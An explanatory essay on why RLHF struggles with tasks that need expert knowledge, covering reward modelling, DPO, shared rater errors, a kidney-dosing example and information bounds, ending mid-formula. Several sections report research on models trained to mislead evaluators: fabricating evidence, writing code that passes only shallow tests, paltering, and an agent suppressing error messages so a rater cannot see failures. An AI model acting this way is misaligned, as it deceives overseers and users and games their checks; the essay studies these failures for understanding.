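# The limits of RLHF on tasks that need deep domain expertise

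## How RLHF works and what expert tasks ask of it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to earn a numerical reward, which a programmer writes as a formula or takes from something like a game score. RLHF bases the reward on human choices instead, which helps when nobody can write down what a good result is.

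*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from preferences back to at least 2011. The modern version comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. The researchers wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, and they wanted non-experts to be able to do the teaching. Their contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. DeepMind (2017) reported that half an hour of such feedback was sometimes enough.

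In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. The post calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify", and RLHF suits tasks of this kind. Choosing a treatment or drafting a contract clause is often hard both to specify and to judge. The post also warns that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct, though whether raters limit what a model can do is a separate question. In one example, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick lines into the scene to help people judge depth, but a visual aid can't replace the pharmacology a rater needs to judge a treatment.

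### Collecting comparisons

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy and written π(y|x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They usually then fine-tune it to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model, π_ref.

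The standard RLHF method for language models dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method. For InstructGPT, it hired about 40 contractors after testing their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their skill at spotting harmful text. The stated criteria did not include knowledge of medicine or law, and most of the work did not require it, because almost half the prompts asked for a piece of writing and another tenth asked for brainstorming.

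The demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers each, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high, which is fair for such an open-ended task. But it doesn't show that the rankings were accurate, because two people with the same misconception will also agree.

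Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer a rater chooses in a comparison is often not correct. The rater only preferred it to the alternatives shown, and every answer may have been wrong.

### Fitting a reward model

Having people judge every answer a model writes during training would be too expensive, so developers train a reward model to score the answers instead. They usually copy the starting model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y).

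Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x. On the right, exp is the exponential function and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. The probability of preferring the higher-reward answer is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

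Training then searches for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, this loss is about 0.13 and little changes. If it puts the chosen answer 2 points behind, the loss is about 2.13 and training pushes hard to reverse the order.

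These formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so no point on the scale separates right answers from wrong ones. The formulas also treat disagreement as noise around one underlying quality. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however large the difference in scores. This accounts for slips, which favor either answer equally often, but not for an error that most raters share. If most raters share an error, the reward model that best fits their labels gives that error a high score.

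Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the choices of raters they had not been trained on. They split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training, so what they had learned generalized to similar raters. Because the test measured only how well the models predicted raters' choices, it could not show whether those choices were right.

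### Optimising the policy

The policy then writes answers to a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Developers can have raters compare answers from the improved policy, but between these rounds the reward model is the only source of feedback.

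The goal of this stage is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

E is an average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy samples. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

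The sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, even when moving away would increase the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

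This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The left side is the best policy under the objective. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any one prompt, β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from this policy. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals this policy, so no other policy does better.

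This solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose β is 0.5 and one answer scores a point higher than another. The odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. If the starting model produced it once for every hundred times it produced the other, the trained policy produces it about seven times for every hundred. An answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training only approximates this solution, because nobody can sum over every possible text to compute Z(x).

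### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same algebra to remove a stage. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

so every policy has an implied reward function. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the awkward Z(x) disappears, because it is the same for both answers and only the gap counts. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

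−log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the recorded comparisons, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and steadier training. Lambert dates its wide adoption to late 2023, but notes that methods with full reinforcement learning have continued to win out despite their cost.

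DPO trains the policy on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. For expert tasks, the comparisons and the starting model are the same as before, and a mistake that raters share now goes directly into the policy.

### A dosing question, and who has to know what

Consider an invented case. A clinician asks a language model how much of a drug to give a patient with poor kidney function. Healthy kidneys clear this drug from the blood. In this patient the usual dose would build up to a harmful level. The model produces three answers:

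- Answer A recommends a reduced dose, says that the size of the reduction depends on a recent measurement of kidney function, and advises checking the drug's level in the blood. It is correct and hedged.
- Answer B recommends the usual dose in fluent, assured prose, with a plausible reason why no adjustment is necessary. It is wrong.
- Answer C remarks that kidney disease can affect many medicines and that caution is wise. It is vague and commits to nothing.

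A hospital pharmacist picks A without much trouble, but the choice draws on several different abilities. One is knowledge of facts, such as how the body clears this drug. Another is judgement about the case, such as how far to cut the dose for this person, whose infection may be severe and whose last blood test may be a week old. A third is the ability to tell whether others' work is good, which here means reading B and seeing that it would hurt someone. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) supports separating such abilities. It lists five components of competence, with domain knowledge separate from the cognitive skills that tough decisions require.

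RLHF needs a starting model with enough knowledge and judgement to sometimes write something like answer A. The rater then has to recognise that answer as the better one. Picking A over B gives the model one bit of information, which does not include the fact about the kidneys. A full ranking of nine answers, without ties, carries about 18 bits. Even if every one of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had come with nine answers, the rankings would fit into about 76 kilobytes, the size of a long essay. That much data can do a lot to steer a model's behaviour but can teach it very little pharmacology. Rafailov and colleagues describe the purpose of such training as selecting desired behaviour from the model's "very wide knowledge and abilities", which presumes that the model already has the knowledge. Demonstrations are the exception, since an expert who writes an answer can put new facts into it.

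This division of labour is attractive because recognising a good answer is usually much easier than writing one, which Lambert calls one of the core intuitions for why comparison data works so well. This is true of backflips and of some professional work. A ward nurse, for example, may spot a dangerous dose without being able to draw up the dosing plan. But recognising a good answer in a specialist field tends to depend on specialist knowledge. A rater who doesn't know that the kidneys clear a particular drug is left to choose between two answers about it by whether they sound careful or confident.

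Raters who lack the expertise a task needs may also not realise that they lack it. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested college students on humour, logic and grammar, as the University of Michigan's *Why we think we know more than we do* recounts. In some of the experiments, the weakest quarter placed themselves around the 60th percentile when they were near the 10th. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing a task well and judging how well you did it take overlapping skills. The effect is still disputed, and the students were grading themselves rather than a machine's answers, so the results are a reason to worry about raters but do little to show that they make the same mistake.

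### Learning confined to the feedback and data provided

How much any of this limits a model depends on what else goes into its training. In the strictest case, developers take the starting model as given, including whatever it absorbed from earlier training, and then train it using only prompts, demonstrations, raters' comparisons and answers the model itself samples. Nobody tests the answers or measures what happens when someone acts on them, so in the dosing case nobody learns how the patient fared. Neither the model nor the rater uses tools such as a search engine or a dose calculator. Raters may use what they already know, but that knowledge reaches the model only through their comparisons and any demonstrations they write.

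Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to work where human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. Confined learning is narrower, because it also excludes new facts about the world. The backflip fits the survey's limit but is not confined learning. Its objective came entirely from a person, in under an hour of that person's time, but the robot also learned from about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that supplied the physics. A language model in plain RLHF has no simulator. It writes one answer, receives one score, and moves on to the next prompt.

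According to Lambert, as of late 2026 RLHF is only one part of post-training for leading models, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on text. RLHF mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability. Other stages use verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test or a known answer to a mathematics problem. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, then finished with some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. The limits of RLHF therefore apply to only one part of post-training, and they matter most where no such check exists, as in a good deal of expert work.

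### Where expertise can get lost

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) groups RLHF's known problems by whether they arise from the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or training the reward model and policy together. It also labels each problem as tractable or fundamental, where fundamental means that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. It lists careless mistakes by tired raters as tractable and "Humans cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well" as fundamental. Among its evidence for the latter, it cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

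Casper and colleagues concede that the line between the two labels is not sharp and depends on how RLHF is defined. Under a loose definition, giving a rater a lab result alongside the answers might still count as RLHF. If RLHF is confined to learning from human feedback, the lab result is excluded and the rater's difficulty remains.

An expert's knowledge of the dosing question can therefore be lost at several points. The label is wrong if the rater picks B. Even with correct labels, the reward model can learn to reward the wrong thing, such as hedging, and its scores have little basis where the comparisons don't cover the answers that matter. The policy may almost never write A, or may drift towards bad answers that score well. A demonstration can record the dose a pharmacist chose but omit what the pharmacist noticed about the patient.

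## What raters reward when they cannot judge the answer

A rater who picks answer B, which confidently recommends the usual dose, may have misread a line or clicked the wrong button. Or the rater may have found B convincing, in which case other raters who don't know how the kidneys handle the drug probably will too. A single label isn't enough to tell which happened. Over thousands of labels, accidental errors cancel out, but the shared belief produces a consistent bias toward answers like B.

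### Slips and shared mistakes

If each rater picks the correct answer 60% of the time and the raters' mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. Developers can therefore tolerate tired or careless raters as long as they collect enough labels.

Now suppose each rater has a 70% chance of preferring B to A. A single rater gets the dosing question right 30% of the time, and a majority of 101 gets it right less than once in 50,000 tries. Extra labels only measure the raters' mistaken preference more precisely. After 100 labels, a developer knows the share of raters who prefer B to within about nine percentage points, and after 10,000, to within about one. Checking whether raters agree doesn't help either. Two raters from this misled group agree 58% of the time, compared with 52% for two from the noisy but sound group, so a developer who kept the data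 with the higher agreement would keep the misled group's.

Even when the optimisation works correctly, RLHF can turn a mistaken preference held by 70% of raters into a model that almost always writes B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that best fits a 70–30 split is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, in favour of B. The exact solution of the training objective then multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(0.85/β), which is about 5.4 at β = 0.5 and about 4,800 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, a model that started out writing A ten times for every B would end up writing B about 480 times for every A.

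Random error does less harm in the same formulas. Raters who are right 60% of the time produce a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A. More reliable raters would produce a larger gap, but this one still favours the right answer. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58.

Real datasets contain both kinds of error, and average accuracy can hide the shared kind. For example, suppose raters are right on 75% of ordinary prompts but only 30% of prompts that depend on a specialist fact. If specialist prompts make up 5% of the dataset, overall accuracy is about 73%, close to the 75% raters would reach if they judged specialist prompts as well as ordinary ones.

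### Style as a substitute for knowledge

When many raters make the same mistake, presentation is the obvious possible explanation, because anyone can see that an answer is long, fluent or confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites separate 2023 studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or verbose. It also cites work by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model against a reward model fitted to upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The trained model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

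Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how often a judge fails to pick a correct answer over an incorrect one. Their judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, an AI model of the kind developers often use in place of people. They took answers to 500 hard requests and had a model plant an error in each, in four different ways. In one example, a database command that deletes inactive accounts became one that deletes every account. Another model then revised each flawed answer twice, once with a user's comment about the fault and once without. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the revision with the comment fixed the fault and the other did not, so the judge had one right choice.

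When the errors were planted, the judge picked the corrected revision in 81% of cases if a small model had written the revisions and in 55% if a larger model had. In a version built on complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54% for the small model and 34% for the larger one. The planted-error figures are more reliable, because human checkers agreed well with the automatic verdicts on whether an error had been fixed, but agreed poorly on the real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the judge's misses to a preference for general stylistic changes over real corrections.

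The study also tested whether a model judges worse where it knows less. A Gemini model acting as judge picked the corrected answer 88% of the time for faults it could repair unaided, and 72% of the time for faults it could repair only after someone pointed them out. This is a small-scale version of the dosing problem, but the rater is a model, and people may fail in other ways. People can also sometimes notice that they don't know enough to judge. The checkers in this study marked the example as unfamiliar for 16 of 110 planted errors, an option that a rater who must choose between two answers doesn't have.

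### Training against people who cannot check

If raters approve answers that look right, a policy trained on their approval could get better at looking right. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they could check the answers. In the first, the model chose between two possible answers to reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, whose passages run to roughly 5,000 tokens, and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. In the second, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, each of which came with 34 unit tests on average.

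The team trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, small even for 2024. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of question, and a general one trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public chooses between two chatbots' answers. For APPS there were too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so the team used a fixed rule instead, which makes the programming half of the study an imitation of RLHF. In a pilot, people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the rule gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

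New evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. The QuALITY evaluators were 35 freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The APPS evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own inputs. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

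| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setting while correctness barely moved. The last column shows the false positive rate, measured only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The paper's headline increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS are percentage-point differences between the two numbers in that column. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

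After training, the models' wrong answers were harder for a hurried reader to catch. On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Its early inventions were sometimes nonsense and its arguments sometimes switched sides halfway, but training made the arguments consistent. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because a statement and statistics that the model had made up seemed to support it. On APPS, the starting model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, against 58% for the starting model's attempt at the same problem. The trained model also wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading the code and relied on their tests.

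As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on the true answers. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. So reinforcement learning itself did not cause most of the effect.

Lack of time can explain why the evaluators approved so many wrong answers before training, but not, by itself, why they approved more afterward. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a QuALITY passage, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at 250 words a minute. That limit was the same before and after training, and they used all of it both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Evaluators with much more time might still have noticed the flaws in the better arguments.

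Haste matters more when we apply the result to specialist work. More time would have let any of these evaluators read the passage, but it would not have taught them the pharmacology needed to judge answer B unless they could also look things up. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill, so we can only infer how raters who lack expertise would behave from how raters who lacked time did. The inference is reasonable, because even unlimited time was not enough for the people who checked summaries for Saunders and colleagues.

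### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more damaging challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, written for the ICLR 2026 blog track. They had meant to build on the experiment and first reran its code. Each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The training code cut each QuALITY story to a few hundred tokens, roughly a tenth of its usual length. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story and scored only the question, the two options and the argument. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can improve only the argument.

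Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the newer model or the written reasoning must account for some of the difference in reward hacking.

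Their rerun covered only QuALITY with the general reward model, and they did not repeat the study with human evaluators. On APPS, they found that the study's code cut off about a third of the prompts and capped programs at 384 tokens, a limit that could itself encourage dense, unreadable code. In a parallel version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

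In a reply included in the same post, the original team says that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real raters have no time to check every answer against a long document. The first point is a weak defence of a result about standard practice, and the original paper mentioned neither choice. The second point is stronger, because a reward model without the passage is a fair stand-in for a rater without the relevant knowledge.

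For expert tasks, the most relevant case is one where the policy could give the right answer but the rater couldn't recognise it. Neither version of the QuALITY experiment tests this, because the original hid the story from both models and the repaired version showed it to both. The programming task comes closest, since the model could read most problems in full and the reward depended only on the two easiest tests. Critics also doubt this result the least. It therefore still provides some evidence that training on shallow approval makes errors harder to catch, but we can infer little about ordinary RLHF from the size of the effect on QuALITY.

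Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and they say it has happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than hired raters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) flagged four misleading habits in an assistant's answers and estimated how much each harmed people, judging by the decisions they went on to make. Before RLHF, unverified claims did about as much damage as paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are true but selective. After RLHF, paltering did more damage, weasel words did less, and empty rhetoric was about as harmful as before. Paltering is hard for a non-specialist to catch because each statement is true and the problem lies in what the answer leaves out.

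### When raters see only part of what happened

Expertise and time are not the only things a rater may lack. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF rewards when part of the relevant situation is out of the rater's sight. Write s for what actually happened, o for what the rater sees of it, and G(s) for how good the outcome truly is. The rater fills the gap with a belief B(s|o), a probability for each course of events that could lie behind what is visible. The rater then judges by the expected value

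G_obs(o) = Σ_s B(s|o) · G(s)

and standard RLHF, which assumes that the rater saw everything, treats this as the true value.

In one example, an AI agent installs graphics software while the rater reads a log of its work. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log stays blank, just as it would if the agent had never tried. Suppose a working installation is worth 6, leaving the system alone 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a hidden failure −6, and half of all attempts fail. An attempt with errors visible is then worth 0.5 on average and an attempt with errors hidden is worth 0, so the agent should attempt the installation and leave errors visible.

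A trusting rater who sees a blank log might put the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, and so value the log at −0.6. Hiding errors then earns the average of 6 and −0.6, which is 2.7, while trying openly still earns 0.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. If the rater instead puts the chance at 90%, a blank log is valued at −5.4 and hiding earns 0.3, so the agent does better by trying openly. With these values, trying openly becomes the better choice once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. Lang and colleagues simulated this example and found the switch exactly where their theory placed it.

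Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. Suppose the policy that looks best and the policy that is best differ in both apparent and true value. The policy that looks best then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger than the best policy's. This difference equals the rater's overestimate of a policy minus the rater's underestimate of it. Compared with the best policy, the rater must therefore overestimate the policy that looks best more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less at a cost in real performance, which it calls overjustification, or both. The result also covers DPO, because DPO learns from the same comparisons.

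Overjustification suggests why sensible raters might reward length. In a second example, the agent installs a programming library, and a successful installation produces no log output by default. A rater who suspects that missing output means the agent skipped the installation will prefer a long, detailed log, even though they dislike reading such logs. When raters can't see the outcome, detail is some evidence of good work. A policy trained on that preference includes the detail whether or not anyone needs it.

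Lang and colleagues were considering hidden events, and they assume a rater who could value the outcome correctly if it were visible. Their formula also applies when the rater lacks knowledge. In the dosing case, the rater reads all of answer B but can't see the drug level in the patient's blood a week later, and relies instead on the belief that the usual dose is safe. The proof does not require that belief to be reasonable.

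### How much a label can say

Random error shrinks the one bit that a comparison can carry. If raters choose wrongly at random with probability e, a comparison carries at most

1 + e · log₂ e + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

bits about which answer is better. At an error rate of 10% this is 0.53 bits. At 30% it is about 0.12 bits, and at 40% only 0.03. A set of 100,000 comparisons with 30% random error therefore carries at most about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes, the length of a note of some 250 words. The true figure is usually lower, because many pairs have an obvious winner and the label on them is no surprise.

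Even a perfect label on the dosing question leaves open whether B was wrong about the kidneys, the patient or the arithmetic.

In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about numerical scores for reasoning. Answers with quite different errors can receive the same score, so the model cannot learn from the score where it went wrong or why. They train a second model to criticise each step in words, and the first model then tries again from the point of failure or an earlier step. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that comments in words helped in the experiment with planted errors. A small model repaired 78% of faults with a comment and 43% without one, and a larger model repaired 96% and 86%.

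A pharmacist who writes "the kidneys clear this drug" states in one line what thousands of comparisons would convey only indirectly. But a rater can write down a mistaken belief just as easily. Both experiments had a source of truth to guard against this. In one, the comments came from the model that had planted the errors. In the other, the model earned a reward only when its new attempt reached a known correct answer.

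### Raters who are reliably wrong

The formula for information gives the same result, 0.12 bits per comparison, for error rates of 30% and 70%. A rater who is always wrong conveys a full bit, the same as one who is always right, because anyone who knew the rater was always wrong could reverse every choice and have perfect labels. In this sense, the raters who prefer B by 70 to 30 are as informative as a group that prefers A by the same margin.

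It is hard to know when to reverse raters' labels. A 70–30 split in favour of B would result if B were better and raters were right 70% of the time, but also if A were better and raters were wrong 70% of the time. Both explanations give every possible set of labels the same probability, so collecting more labels cannot show which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a broader result about inferring what people want from how they behave. Many combinations of a goal and a method of pursuing it, including methods with systematic faults, can explain the same behaviour. They show that even a reasonable preference for simplicity fails to separate the true combination from others that would lead to very bad decisions. Inferring what people want therefore requires some assumption about their goals, or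 about how they go wrong, that does not come from observing their behaviour.

For factual questions, a developer can use a few known answers to check whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. If raters are right either 70% or 30% of the time, the majority result from 25 comparisons with known answers will correctly show which about 98% of the time. This works only if the raters have the same error rate on every kind of question. Real raters are more likely to be right about most drugs and wrong about the few that the kidneys clear, and reversing all their choices would correct the bad labels but ruin the good ones. The developer then needs known answers for each kind of case that raters tend to get wrong, and has to suspect that such a kind exists.

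Knowing exactly what raters believe helps a learner but is not always enough. Lang and colleagues simulated a learner with a correct model of the rater's belief, and it found the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the remaining case, the labels fitted several different sets of values for the outcomes, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. The comparisons determine only the average value of those two outcomes, however many are collected.

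### Cao's lower bound

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, turns limited feedback into a minimum rate of failure. Suppose there are M possible correct decisions, all equally likely, and exactly one is right in the case at hand. A rater who knows the case sends feedback that carries at most C bits about it, and a learner must choose a decision from that feedback. When every wrong decision counts as a complete failure, the bound is

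failure rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible decisions, log₂ M is 10, so if the feedback carries 3 bits, the learner fails at least 1 − 4/10 = 60% of the time. The learner could nearly reach this minimum with a rater who named the right decision 40% of the time and otherwise named one of the others at random, which would convey about 3 bits. Three error-free yes-or-no answers only narrow the 1,024 options to 128, and a learner who guesses among those fails more than 99% of the time.

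Dataset size does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't get past the bound. That holds when each label concerns a new case, as in Cao's set-up, where a thousand labels describe a thousand different targets, with 3 bits for each. But several independent labels on the same case can get past the bound, just as 101 mediocre raters could settle a question that one could not. Two labels can carry up to 6 bits about the case, which lowers the bound to 30%, and three can carry up to 9 bits, which lowers it to zero.

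Adding raters gets past this limit only if their errors are independent. Cao splits feedback into two stages, forming a judgement and then expressing it. If all the raters share the same mistaken view of how the body clears a drug, asking more of them shows that view more exactly, but cannot provide more information about the right dose than the view contains. If the view contains 3 bits of that information, the minimum error rate stays at 60% for any number of raters.

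The bound also assumes that nothing in the prompt helps identify the right decision, which is a strange assumption for medicine, because a patient's chart contains a lot of information about the right dose. A starting model with some pharmacology knowledge can use that information. If the chart and that knowledge narrow 1,024 options to 32 equally likely ones, the minimum failure rate with the same 3 bits of feedback falls to 20%, and with 16 options it falls to zero. A trained model also usually answers a new patient's question with no rater present. It can do that only because the relation between kidney function and the right dose carries over from one patient to the next, and the proof leaves that relation out. Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real feedback to future work, so for now the 3 bits are an illustration, not an estimate of how much information any rater conveys.

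## What a reward model learns from comparisons that leave things out

Even if every rater knows how the kidneys clear the drug and judges each answer by its true quality, r*, the reward model learns only from the pairs those raters saw, and those pairs may not include any whose answers differ in dose.

Take a reward with two features. Clarity, c, runs from 0 to 1, and d is 1 if the dose is right and 0 if it is wrong:

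r(y) = w_c · c(y) + w_d · d(y)

Suppose the true weights are w_c = 1 for clarity and w_d = 4 for the dose, and every answer in the dataset recommends the usual dose, so compared answers differ only in clarity. The dose terms then cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving w_c · (c(y₁) − c(y₂)). Training can estimate w_c well, but it cannot estimate w_d from any number of these comparisons, because w_d values of 4, 0 and −1 all give the recorded choices the same probability.

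The policy is then optimised using a value of w_d that the labels don't determine. At β = 0.5, if two answers are equally clear, the odds of the right dose over the wrong one rise about 3,000-fold when w_d is 4, stay the same when it is 0, and fall to about a seventh when it is −1. The value of w_d depends on the reward model's initial weights and on any penalty for large weights, which pulls it towards zero. A reward model copied from a capable language model may start out scoring the right dose higher, but training on these comparisons can't correct it if it doesn't.

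The same problem arises when two features always vary together. Suppose every compared answer is either clear and right or unclear and wrong. The data then fix only the sum of the weights, 5, so weights of 5 on clarity and 0 on correctness fit as well as the true weights of 1 and 4. With the first pair, the fluent wrong answer B scores 5 and a correct answer A with a clarity of 0.5 scores 2.5, although their true scores are 1 and 4.5. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, blame this kind of correlation for medical models' failure to distinguish safety from fluency.

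Real comparisons by specialists can come close to the clarity-only case. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by clinicians who also scored the answers for harm and accuracy. They found that a substantial fraction of the comparisons carried no positive safety signal.

### Measuring what the comparisons miss

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) measures gaps in comparison data with a concentrability coefficient. The coefficient compares a reward model's error on the answers of a target policy, a policy we would like the trained model to match, with its error on the pairs in the dataset. It is large when a reward model can fit the dataset closely and still be badly wrong about the target policy.

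For two answers y and y′, the reward model's error about the gap between them is

e_r(y, y′) = [r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]

and the coefficient is

C = max{0, sup_r E[e_r(y, y′)] / √E[e_r(y₁, y₂)²]}

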